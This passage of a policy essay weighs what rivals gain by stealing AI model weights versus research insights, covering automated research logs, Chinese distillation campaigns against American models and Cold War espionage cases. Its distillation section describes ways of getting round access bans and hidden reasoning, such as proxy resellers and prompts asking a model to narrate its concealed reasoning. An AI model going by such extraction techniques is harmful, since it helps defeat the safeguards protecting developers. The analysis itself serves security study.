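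Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Further training then adjusts the first model towards answers the second scores highly. An adversary that obtained the method before it was published would not have gained a model to deploy, but it could have made every language model it trained much more useful and better at doing what people wanted. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that this advantage would have compounded with each generation of models.

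The example benefits from hindsight. The 2017 paper they cite for the method tested it on video games and simulated robots, and OpenAI published its best-known application to language models in 2022. A spy who read the lab's notes in 2016 would have had to recognise the importance of an idea whose main use was still years away. Publication then made the method freely available to everyone. Insights can also lose their value when a better technique replaces them or another lab discovers them independently.

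Whether a thief gains more from stealing weights or methods depends on how long the methods stay useful and how often the thief trains a new model. Suppose a follower's methods are eight months behind the leader's. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, it needs twice as much computing power to train an equally good model. It plans three training runs at $600 million each. If it steals the leader's methods, it can train the same three models for $300 million each, saving $900 million. Stealing the weights of a model as good as the first of the three would save it one run, or $600 million.

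But if the follower would have discovered those methods itself after the first run, stealing them saves only $300 million, half as much as stealing the weights. In this example, the methods are worth more only if the follower would otherwise have lacked them for more than two runs. A real follower might also steal both and use the weights while it applies the methods to its next model.

### What a thief needs to use an insight

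Brass-Gershovich and colleagues caution that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out. A thief without these could still sell it or use it to fill one gap. The value of insights therefore varies more from thief to thief than the value of weights.

Stolen know-how favours the strongest followers. A Chinese lab that already trains large models may need only the idea, because it has the people and equipment to develop it. To illustrate how good methods can make up for weaker hardware, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reports that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models came close to leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. DeepSeek's example also shows that a capable follower can develop good methods of its own, which reduces what it would gain by stealing.

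Some insights can be cheap to apply, such as techniques that improve a finished model or help it use tools and reason through a task. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams could use them to improve publicly available models without paying for a full training run. Open models therefore lower the value of stolen weights by offering a free alternative, but raise the value of stolen refinement techniques by giving the thief a strong model to improve.

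None of this proves that insights are worth more than weights overall. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not try to measure the damage from stealing particular insights. The experts they consulted rated attacks and defences, and only one of the 20 workshop participants listed AI research as an area of expertise. Their comparison of the value of insights and weights is therefore an argument, supported by examples, from people who specialise mainly in security.

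They also take no position on which insights a lab should protect. They say this depends on, among other things, whether the insight could enable harm, how likely others are to discover it and what the lab's competitors are doing. Some insights may do more good if the lab publishes them. They even describe a lab that reasonably protects its weights more strongly than its insights because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

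### When research leaves a written record

Automated research changes the comparison between weights and know-how because it puts more of a lab's know-how into files. A human researcher may remember that an experiment failed, suspect the reason and never write either down. An AI system usually keeps no memory of a task once its session ends, so any system that continues the work later needs the code, the results and some account of what was tried. The lab also has reason to keep these records so staff can check the work.

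In one example from Moonshot's announcement, Kimi K3 took about two hours to reproduce a set of known relations in astrophysics, a job that Moonshot says would typically take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. The model compared more than 20 papers, found inconsistencies in published formulas and wrote over 3,000 lines of code. A person might have kept some of those findings in their head, but a thief who copied the model's files and logs could get the method along with the result.

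The record can include the model's intermediate reasoning. Moonshot trained K3 to work with its earlier thinking in view and warns that K3's output may become highly unstable if the surrounding software doesn't return all of that thinking to the model. The software therefore has to keep the reasoning at least until the task ends. If the lab stores it longer, a thief could learn which ideas the model rejected and why, but would still need to check the model's written reasons because they may not be accurate.

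AI developers already use models for work of this kind on their own products. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimisation, which means rewriting the small programs that carry out a model's main calculations on its chips. OpenAI puts agent effort in its research organisation at 3.1 workdays for every human workday, or about three-quarters of the combined total. A great deal of detailed work therefore passes through software that could record it, though this doesn't mean that three-quarters of the organisation's insights are in agent logs.

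The records are easier to copy than a researcher's memory, but they may be harder to use than a colleague's short explanation, because thousands of agents can produce more text than anyone can read, much of it repetitive or wrong. A thief could search the archive with its own AI models, but it might do better to look for the summaries that agents write for their human supervisors, which would be smaller and easier to copy unnoticed.

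Automation can also reduce the number of people who need access. Dean's estimate of 1,000 employees with broad knowledge of a lab's insights applies to a lab where people do most of the research. If AI systems did more of it, the lab could let a smaller group see the complete results. Rivals would then have fewer people to hire or bribe, and fewer employees might reveal something by accident.

But a small number of accounts may then give access to much more. An employee who once had to ask several colleagues about their work could instead ask an internal assistant with access to all their code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants and research automation systems might show people information they lack permission to see. Whether automation makes know-how safer therefore depends heavily on how the lab limits what each system can read and whom it can answer.

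Stolen weights may also contain some of a lab's know-how. A lab might train its automated researcher on internal documents and code so that it learns the lab's methods, and Banerjee points out that a thief could then extract some of them by questioning the stolen model. A reader of the post doubted this, arguing that current models do not reveal all the techniques used to train them and that those techniques are probably not in their training data. Both can be right, since the risk depends on whether the lab puts its secrets into the training data. A thief would also have to test the model's answers, because some of the methods it describes could be plausible but made up.

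Applying stolen insights takes skilled people, so a rival short of researchers could also benefit from stealing the weights of an automated researcher, which could do some of that work. Banerjee doubts the commercial value of weights but makes an exception for an unreleased model that greatly speeds up research, for example fivefold. The thief could use such a model to understand the stolen records, test the ideas in them, and then look for new ones. The thief would still need enough chips to run both the model and the experiments.

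## Are papers, departures and distillation carrying less?

Theft is more tempting when rivals can learn less without it, and in 2025 and 2026 how much they could learn varied a great deal by route. The leading labs now publish less about how they build their models. But researchers keep changing employers, and Chinese companies distil American models on a very large scale. Rivals can't learn from a model that its lab hasn't yet released.

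### Papers

Labs kept their methods secret before they had AI systems that could do research. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, architecture and training data, citing competition and safety. Google DeepMind, which had published more freely, tightened its rules later. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A DeepMind researcher told the newspaper they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers for general use now.

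A six-month embargo is a moderate handicap. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, a follower with six-month-old methods needs about 1.7 times as many chips as the leader to get the same result. The handicap is smaller if the follower discovers some of the embargoed ideas itself or hires someone who knows them.

A more recent example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR a high level of access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some of the removals hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

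This shows that at least one leading lab thinks rivals could use what it knows about speeding up research, but it is weaker evidence that the lab has become more secretive. Companies seldom let outsiders see such records, so rivals may learn more from even a heavily redacted assessment than they would have learned a few years ago.

A lab can publish as many papers as before and leave out the techniques that matter most, so counting papers would not show whether they reveal less. Who publishes also matters, because a company in fifth place can still learn a lot from the one in third. DeepSeek described how it trained R1 in a paper that Nature published in September 2025, and Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights along with some of the code for running it.

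Other developers therefore learn less from the leading labs' papers than they did in 2017. Much of that decline came before automated research, so rivals have already had several years to adjust. They have done so partly by hiring people from the leading labs and distilling those labs' models.

### Departures

Researchers still move between American labs with few legal obstacles. California law voids almost any agreement that stops an employee from joining a competitor, and most of the leading American labs are based there. In the summer of 2025 Meta made very large pay offers to staff a new "superintelligence" group. A memo from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, listed 11 recruits, most of them from OpenAI.

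Some experienced people have also gone to Chinese companies. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google in early 2025 to lead fundamental AI research. That December, Tencent named Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist.

Labs try to limit what leaves with their staff. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-compete agreements in Britain to keep some departing researchers from working for rivals for up to a year. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. Such a lawsuit is poor evidence that less knowledge is leaving with staff, since companies sue over departures when people are leaving. Even if a court orders former employees to return files, they will still remember which experiments failed.

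A non-compete agreement only delays the transfer of knowledge, though some of what a researcher knows will be worthless after a year away.

Restricting what employees know can do more, because a researcher who never saw a result can't take it to a competitor. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had limited which staff could know about its new models during development. Automated research could let labs tighten such limits further, since fewer people would need access. For now, hiring a leading lab's staff is still a better way to learn how it works than reading its papers.

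### Distillation

The evidence is most detailed for distillation, and it shows heavy use. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, traces the dispute to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. In February 2026 three American labs published accounts of distillation campaigns. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies used "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", according to Mahmood, who testified to the same committee in April.

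Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through more than 24,000 accounts, according to testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee by Toner (2026). That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach, so a lab that checks accounts one at a time could easily miss a campaign.

Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A follower can therefore start learning from a model almost as soon as it goes on sale.

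On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published the American government's most detailed accusation of distillation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They alleged that six companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

| Company | When, according to the agencies | Models it queried | What it was trying to improve |
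|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | R1 and V3: reasoning, writing, legal work, agent functions |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Kimi K2 and K3: software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Qwen: software engineering, customer service |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | M2: reasoning, software engineering |
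| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT | Step 4: coding, agent functions |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude, GPT-5.5 | Its own models |

The entry on Moonshot matters most for the argument about theft. The agencies say the company used significant amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train K3, an open-weight model. If they are right, distillation gave a free model some of the capabilities of a leading American one.

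The companies had to get around the labs' bans on users in China. NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of "transfer stations", resellers that pass a customer's questions to the American model and hide where they came from. Other requests went through cloud providers, or through services that offer many models and strip out information about the user. Companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If a lab blocked one path, software automatically switched to another. The companies also checked the quality of the answers in case the lab was tampering with them.

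Some of the requests sought the model's reasoning as well as its answers. A student model learns more from a worked solution than from a bare result, so labs often hide a model's full reasoning from customers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes prompts that asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. According to *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026), the security firm Xint reported a flaw in October 2026 that let its researchers move reasoning traces between OpenAI models, which could make distillation cheaper.

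### How much distillation explains

NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of these companies' AI development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the distillation campaigns. But the number of queries shows how much a company took, and is weak evidence of how much its models improved as a result. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted, although it may have taken far more from other labs or escaped detection.

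The agencies' dates also contain an error. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1 came out. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 for a later version of V3, but only after the period the agencies give.

Some of the activity the agencies describe isn't clearly distillation, or isn't clearly wrongful. MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for internal software development, as many companies do. Moonshot's listed sources include gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI published. These examples don't refute the main accusation, which matches what the labs had reported separately. But they do make the agencies' account better evidence that distillation was happening than of how much each company depended on it.

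China rejects the accusations. The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied them before the State Department sent a cable in April asking American diplomats to raise the issue with other governments. TechRadar quoted the embassy as saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". After the September advisory, an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. According to The Next Web, the agencies said only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns and did not claim that Beijing had directed them.

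### Whether the labs can stop it

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that labs look for suspicious patterns across accounts, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance. They also want labs and cloud companies to share what they find, because a campaign spread over several providers may look harmless to each one. When a lab suspects distillation, they recommend that it subtly alter its model's answers so that the student model learns less from them.

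Giving worse answers to customers suspected of distillation could hurt honest ones. The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would have no way of knowing the answers were worse. The tactic might also fail against the companies it is aimed at, since they already test answers for tampering.

Earlier attempts to shut distillers out had limited success. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a House committee reported in April 2026 that American labs had tightened access after DeepSeek's distillation, but that Chinese users and companies kept getting in through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad. Toner says the labs' wider efforts against misuse have had "mixed success" and that they must weigh prevention against easy access to their products. A lab that demanded proof of identity from every customer would stop more distillers but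 lose some sales.

Chinese companies can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop, but these purchases are much harder to prevent. The company training the student model never contacts the lab, so the lab has no suspicious account to close.

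The American government could make distillation riskier through the courts or sanctions. Just Security argues for using existing legal powers in stages of increasing severity. Martindale's article reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. But if penalties became so harsh that a company faced the same sanctions for distilling a model as for stealing it, distillation would lose one of its main advantages over theft.

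So far, rivals do not seem to be running out of ways to learn from released models. A lab can make distillation slower and more expensive, but it would probably have to stop selling a model to prevent it entirely. The success of the distillation campaigns gives a lab reason to consider withdrawing at least its best model from sale.

### How far open models trail

A company can still download an open model, even if it neither hires from the leaders nor distils their products. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old, and it depends on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models.

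Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares results from public benchmarks with results from private ones, whose questions developers have not seen. Both show much the same trend, but the public benchmarks understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to a public test, either deliberately or because the questions ended up in its training data.

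Private tests can also be unfair to open models. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, some of which may serve a degraded version. The people who run WeirdML, one of the private benchmarks, wrote the post, and they say that they, METR and Epoch AI all choose their hosts carefully. They call their data the best they could find with moderate effort.

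A difference of this size could change a thief's decision. In the earlier worked example, theft was not worthwhile for a rival that could use an open model three months behind the leader. If public tests have hidden half the gap and the open model is really six months behind, theft gains the rival six months and, on average, $0.8 billion.

The gap also varies by task. K3, for example, did poorly in the British and American hacking evaluation. Distilled models may be weakest in areas like hacking, because the original lab's safeguards block the questions a distiller would need answered. In his April memo on distillation, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that foreign companies could release products that appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, ASIS International reports. Open models therefore reduce the motive to steal a model for ordinary commercial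 uses much more than for hacking.

### Models before release

The argument that rivals are losing other ways to catch up is strongest for models that a lab has not yet released. How much rivals lose depends on how long the lab waits to release each model, and labs rarely publish the dates needed to work that out.

Known delays between training a model and releasing it range from weeks to many months. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released the model seven months later. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. The delay was two to five months if he meant the version released in June 2024, or six to nine if he meant the October version. Labs spend some of this time on further training and safety tests, so staff had a finished model to use for less than the full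 delay.

Outside testing gives a minimum for how long a lab has a model before releasing it. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists METR's access to GPT-5 as the longest documented among recent models. That access began on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release, and OpenAI's own staff must have had some version of GPT-5 before METR did. Under a European code of practice from the same month, at least 20 business days, also four weeks, is appropriate for most such evaluations.

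Outsiders have since seen more of what labs keep inside. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR organized the exercise around companies rather than product launches so that it could be repeated regularly. But METR was studying whether AI agents might escape human control, not how long each model had been in use. The companies could also redact what they had told METR, or leave the project without an announcement.

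These cases don't show that delays are getting longer. GPT-4's seven-month delay in 2022 and 2023 was longer than the documented minimum for GPT-5. But a delay, an embargo on papers or a non-compete agreement of the same length sets rivals back further if the leader's research speeds up. The table shows how much unaided research the leader's progress during each delay would equal if its research multiplier stayed constant.

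| Delay | No AI help | Multiplier of 3 | Multiplier of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of testing before release | 1 month | 3 months | 5 months |
| Six-month embargo on a paper | 6 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| Seven months from training to release | 7 months | 21 months | 35 months |
| One-year non-compete agreement | 12 months | 36 months | 60 months |

Rivals would therefore learn less from a lab's papers, departing staff and released models even if the lab didn't change its publication rules, contracts or release schedule. This is mostly a forecast for now, and the effect would be smaller if research ran into diminishing returns or if rivals had their own automated researchers.

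A government can also restrict who may use a model. In June 2026, an American order led Anthropic to switch off two models, which would have cut off distillers along with everyone else. But the more widely used model was off too briefly to show whether rivals would turn to other methods.

By December 2026 the delay before release had become part of a debate about slowing AI development. Amodei has proposed a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a lab could not use a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the idea but would also bar labs from using a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days.

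Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms suggests why the release date matters to such proposals. When the risk of disaster is moderate, the firms can hold each other to a slow pace only if the lag between building a capability and deploying it is short enough. When the risk is high enough, they can do so whatever the lag.

The two versions of the waiting period would also affect theft differently. Under Amodei's, a lab could keep its newest model private while it waited, and for those two or three months a rival with a stolen copy could use the model for research that its owner was forbidden to do. Patel's condition would not remove that advantage, but rivals could spend the same three months distilling the model, so they would gain less by stealing it.

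## Does espionage rise when other routes close?

The Cold War provides the best-documented evidence on whether countries steal more technology when they are less able to buy it. Western governments limited what the communist bloc could buy by agreeing on lists of restricted technology through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. East German and Soviet spies stole a great deal while those controls were in force, but it is harder to show that they stole more because of the controls.

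### East Germany's stolen research

Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, measured what East Germany gained from its industrial spying. They used a database from the Stasi, the East German security ministry, which lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that informants in the West supplied between 1968 and 1989. Each entry has a date, a source and keywords. By matching the most common keywords to 16 industrial sectors, they were able to assign 151,627 of the items to sectors. About two-thirds of those concerned computers, electronics and office equipment.

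East German companies could request specific technology through espionage. In November 1986 the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena applied for documents and samples of a 1-megabit memory chip. In 1988 informants code-named Zelter and Joker delivered technology for making it.

To estimate the economic effect, Glitz and Meyersson compared each sector's total factor productivity, which is how much it produces from a given amount of labour and machinery, in West and East Germany. They tested whether the gap in a sector narrowed more over three years when the Stasi had received more information about that sector in the previous three. They controlled for the initial size of the gap, patent applications (a rough measure of each side's own research) and lasting differences between sectors. One standard deviation more information, a typical difference in the data, raised East German productivity by about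 7% relative to West German productivity.

This result could mislead if the Stasi had concentrated on sectors that were about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the analysis using only differences in information that the Stasi was unlikely to have planned, such as the loss when a productive informant stopped reporting, and the estimated effect was larger. They also checked 18 other developed countries, which had no access to the stolen information. Only Luxembourg's productivity gap with West Germany was linked to the amount of information the Stasi received, and that link was weak and in the direction of a wider gap.

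East Germany's overall gain from spying was modest. The 2017 version of the study estimated that without the spying, East German productivity would have been about 6% lower relative to West German productivity by the end of the Cold War. Glitz and Meyersson (2020) raised the figure to 13.3% in the published version. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the gain at roughly €10 billion a year. Even so, West German industry was nearly three times as productive as East German industry in 1989.

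### Whether the embargo was the reason

Glitz and Meyersson write that East German spying was largely a response to the Western embargo, and that East Germany relied more on spying as the embargo tightened in the 1980s. The Stasi's yearly totals partly support this. Informants supplied 12,145 items in 1971, when relations between the blocs were improving, and 6,740 in 1979. Relations then worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the total rose to 15,658 in 1988.

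But East Germany also had other reasons to steal more. During the 1970s its leaders decided to make the country a world leader in computing, and they spent heavily on making microchips and infiltrating Western companies such as IBM and Siemens. The Stasi also recruited more informants from the mid-1980s. Because East Germany wanted chips more and had more spies, it would probably have stolen more even if the embargo had stayed the same.

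If theft replaces trade, stolen information should be worth most in sectors where a country can import least. Glitz and Meyersson tested this by dividing their data into four groups according to how much less East Germany imported than West Germany, relative to output. The estimated benefit of stolen information did not differ significantly between the groups. It was smallest in the group with the largest import gap, although that estimate was imprecise. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that stolen know-how and imported goods may have made each other more useful, which would have offset the extra value of theft where imports were scarce.

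This is evidence against the idea that theft automatically becomes more valuable when other routes close. But it concerns the value of the information, not how hard the Stasi tried to get it. A government may spy more after losing access to a technology, even if the results are disappointing.

The records show more clearly that spying displaced East Germany's own research. Sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. Glitz and Meyersson think the embargo and the supply of well-placed informants together made spying cheap compared with research. The head of the Stasi's scientific branch put the benefits at more than 1.5 billion East German marks a year by the end of the 1980s. The last chief of the foreign intelligence service put the operational budget of the whole service at about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. Neither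 official was impartial, but if the figures are even roughly right, spying was worthwhile with or without an embargo.

Stolen information also helped most where East Germany was already close behind. The estimated effect was about 12 times as large in the quarter of the data with the smallest productivity gaps as in the quarter with the largest gaps, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. A Chinese lab a few months behind an American one would therefore be more likely to benefit from stolen research than a country with no AI industry, whether or not the American lab had stopped publishing.

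### Soviet collection during détente and after

The Soviet Union ran a larger programme. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in the scientific branch of the KGB, the Soviet security service. In 1981 and 1982 he gave about 4,000 documents to French intelligence, which called him Farewell. France shared the documents with the United States, and the CIA drew on this kind of material for a 1985 assessment, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*.

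According to that assessment, Soviet weapons ministries sent requests to the Military-Industrial Commission, which set a priority and budget for each one and passed it to the KGB, military intelligence or civilian bodies that dealt with foreigners, such as the trade ministry. By the early 1980s the commission was issuing more than 3,500 requests a year, and the collectors met about a third of them. Ministries then reported what they had saved, estimating, for example, that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved their aviation and radar industries about five years of development and 35 million roubles.

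Those estimates of savings may be too high. A ministry had reason to praise a document it had asked for, and the CIA published the figures while the Reagan administration was trying to persuade its allies to tighten export controls. But the requests are still good evidence that Soviet engineers regularly used spies as a source of technology.

Some of this collection plainly replaced legal purchases that export controls had blocked. The Soviet Union used front companies and false export papers to buy restricted manufacturing equipment, steps it would not have needed if the equipment had been on open sale.

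The growth of the KGB's scientific spying is harder to explain by the closing of other routes. Gus Weiss, a White House official who worked on the Farewell documents, later wrote that the KGB created its scientific directorate at the start of the 1970s. Détente was beginning then, and trade and scientific exchange with the West were increasing. Soviet intelligence officers joined visiting delegations, and Weiss describes a guest at the aircraft maker Boeing who put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Opening a route can therefore also increase theft, because the thief gains access and learns what is worth taking.

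### The atomic bomb

Nuclear research is the nearest historical parallel to a lab that stops publishing altogether, and in that case the lack of new papers alerted a rival to the importance of the work. American physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission in 1940. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the subject had vanished from Western journals. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

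Soviet spying had already begun, however. In 1941 a source in London gave Soviet intelligence a British government report on how to build an atomic bomb. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949.

Estimates of the time saved by Soviet atomic spying are fairly modest. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway writes that the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, two or three years later than it did. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress put the time saved at 18 months or more. Spying sped up the design, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. Its scientists also had to check the stolen information,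 since a mistake or a deliberate falsehood could have delayed them by months.

Even these estimates depend on guesses about what Soviet scientists would otherwise have done. They were working on their own design but set it aside because copying a bomb known to work was safer. In 1951, after the copy had already given them a working bomb, they tested their own design, which was lighter and nearly twice as powerful.

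Britain lost access to the same research but responded by building its own bomb. Its scientists had worked on the American project during the war, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most of the cooperation. Britain tested its bomb in October 1952. It had an advantage over most followers because many of its scientists remembered what they had learned at Los Alamos, and it had good reasons not to spy on its most important ally. How a follower responded when the United States closed the legal route therefore depended on what it already knew and how much it had to lose if caught spying.

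### Copying without catching up

East Germany spied most heavily on the computers, electronics and office equipment sector. It stole many designs from some of the world's leading companies but still fell further behind West Germany. West German productivity in the sector was 4.8 times East German productivity in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the gap would have grown to about 6.6 times without the spying.

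The East German company Carl Zeiss Jena presented its first samples of a 1-megabit chip in September 1988. Japanese companies had been mass-producing such chips for about two years and were already preparing the next generation. East Germany could steal designs and samples but not the experience of running a modern chip factory, and the embargo made the necessary machines hard to buy.

The Soviet Union had the same trouble with computers. In the late 1960s its government decided to base a family of machines on IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. The first Soviet models appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had brought out a successor. The choice gave Soviet users access to a large stock of Western software, but it drew engineers away from Soviet designs and tied the country to a product IBM was replacing.

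Meyersson, quoted by the technology and security news site OODA Loop, calls espionage "a way to keep up" but not a strategy for becoming a world leader. That limit may matter little to a follower that only wants to avoid losing ground, but it matters more to a country that hopes to overtake the leader with stolen work, especially if spying has replaced some of its own research.

A stolen automated researcher might escape this limit, because it could help the thief make the next advance instead of only reproducing the last one. None of the Cold War cases tests that possibility, since a stolen computer design didn't do research.

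### Theft while legal exchange was open

Countries have also stolen from partners with which they traded freely. Kao and Tadepalli (2026) write in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* that fear of French spying was part of the reason for the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, the main American law on the subject. France wanted a computer industry that could compete with America's, and American officials suspected it of using industrial espionage to build one. France was an ally and could buy American computers, hire American engineers and read American journals.

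Kao and Tadepalli also compiled 164 publicly disclosed cases of economic espionage against American companies between 1995 and 2024. China benefited from 80% of them. For most of that period, Chinese companies could buy American technology, invest in the United States and hire people who had trained there. The number of cases suggests that open exchange did not make theft unnecessary.

Open exchange doesn't give a rival everything, though. In one of Kao and Tadepalli's cases, an employee of an American irrigation company passed its pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor. Companies seldom publish or sell such information. A country may therefore learn a great deal legally and still steal what it can't get that way. The number of thefts alone doesn't show how many more a further restriction would cause.

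Research on hacking suggests that rivalry matters more than lack of access. American University's *Blocking exports and raising tariffs is a bad defense against cyber espionage* (2025) describes a study that tested whether state-sponsored hackers target countries their own country depends on for technology or countries with similar industries. Dependence had some effect, but industrial similarity was the better predictor. The author warns that blocking exports might even increase hacking.

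Both findings fit the East German data. A country with a similar industry is a direct competitor and has the engineers to use what it steals. For AI, this suggests that the closest followers already have a strong motive to steal, even while other routes are open, and that closing those routes would strengthen that motive.

### The Ding case

In the clearest proven theft from a leading AI company, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took thousands of pages on the chips, data centres and software that Google uses to train large AI models, but not the models themselves. Ding joined Google in May 2019. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, he began taking documents three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him.

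A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024, and prosecutors expanded the case in February 2025. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. To prove economic espionage, but not theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

On 20 August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts but upheld the theft counts. He found too little evidence that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government or known that he would. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes his description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that prosecutors had tied Ding to Chinese technology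 companies but not to the state.

Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that Ding must also pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He is appealing the conviction, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

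The timing doesn't suggest that Ding stole because other routes had closed. The thefts began in 2022, before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China that October and before OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 in 2023. Google had never published much of what he took. He appears to have wanted a career in a new company, a motive that could arise at any stage of a race between labs.

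### The recorder at OpenAI

In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national and OpenAI engineer who had worked for the company since July 2025. Officials described the case in much stronger terms than the charge did. On 30 September OpenAI staff had found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says people often discussed confidential research, product plans and dealings with governments there. Alfozan had no authority to attend those meetings.

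According to the FBI, a camera that OpenAI added to the room recorded Alfozan checking behind the television. Tucker (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* that staff also found a second recorder in a bag with his wallet and identification. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data.

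Prosecutors charged Alfozan only with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, an offence that carries up to five years in prison. They did not charge him with espionage or theft of trade secrets. But the attorney general called the episode an alleged attempt to steal sensitive communications, and the director of national intelligence linked it to a race for "super intelligence". By mid-October, prosecutors had not publicly alleged a motive or claimed that a foreign government had directed him (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*).

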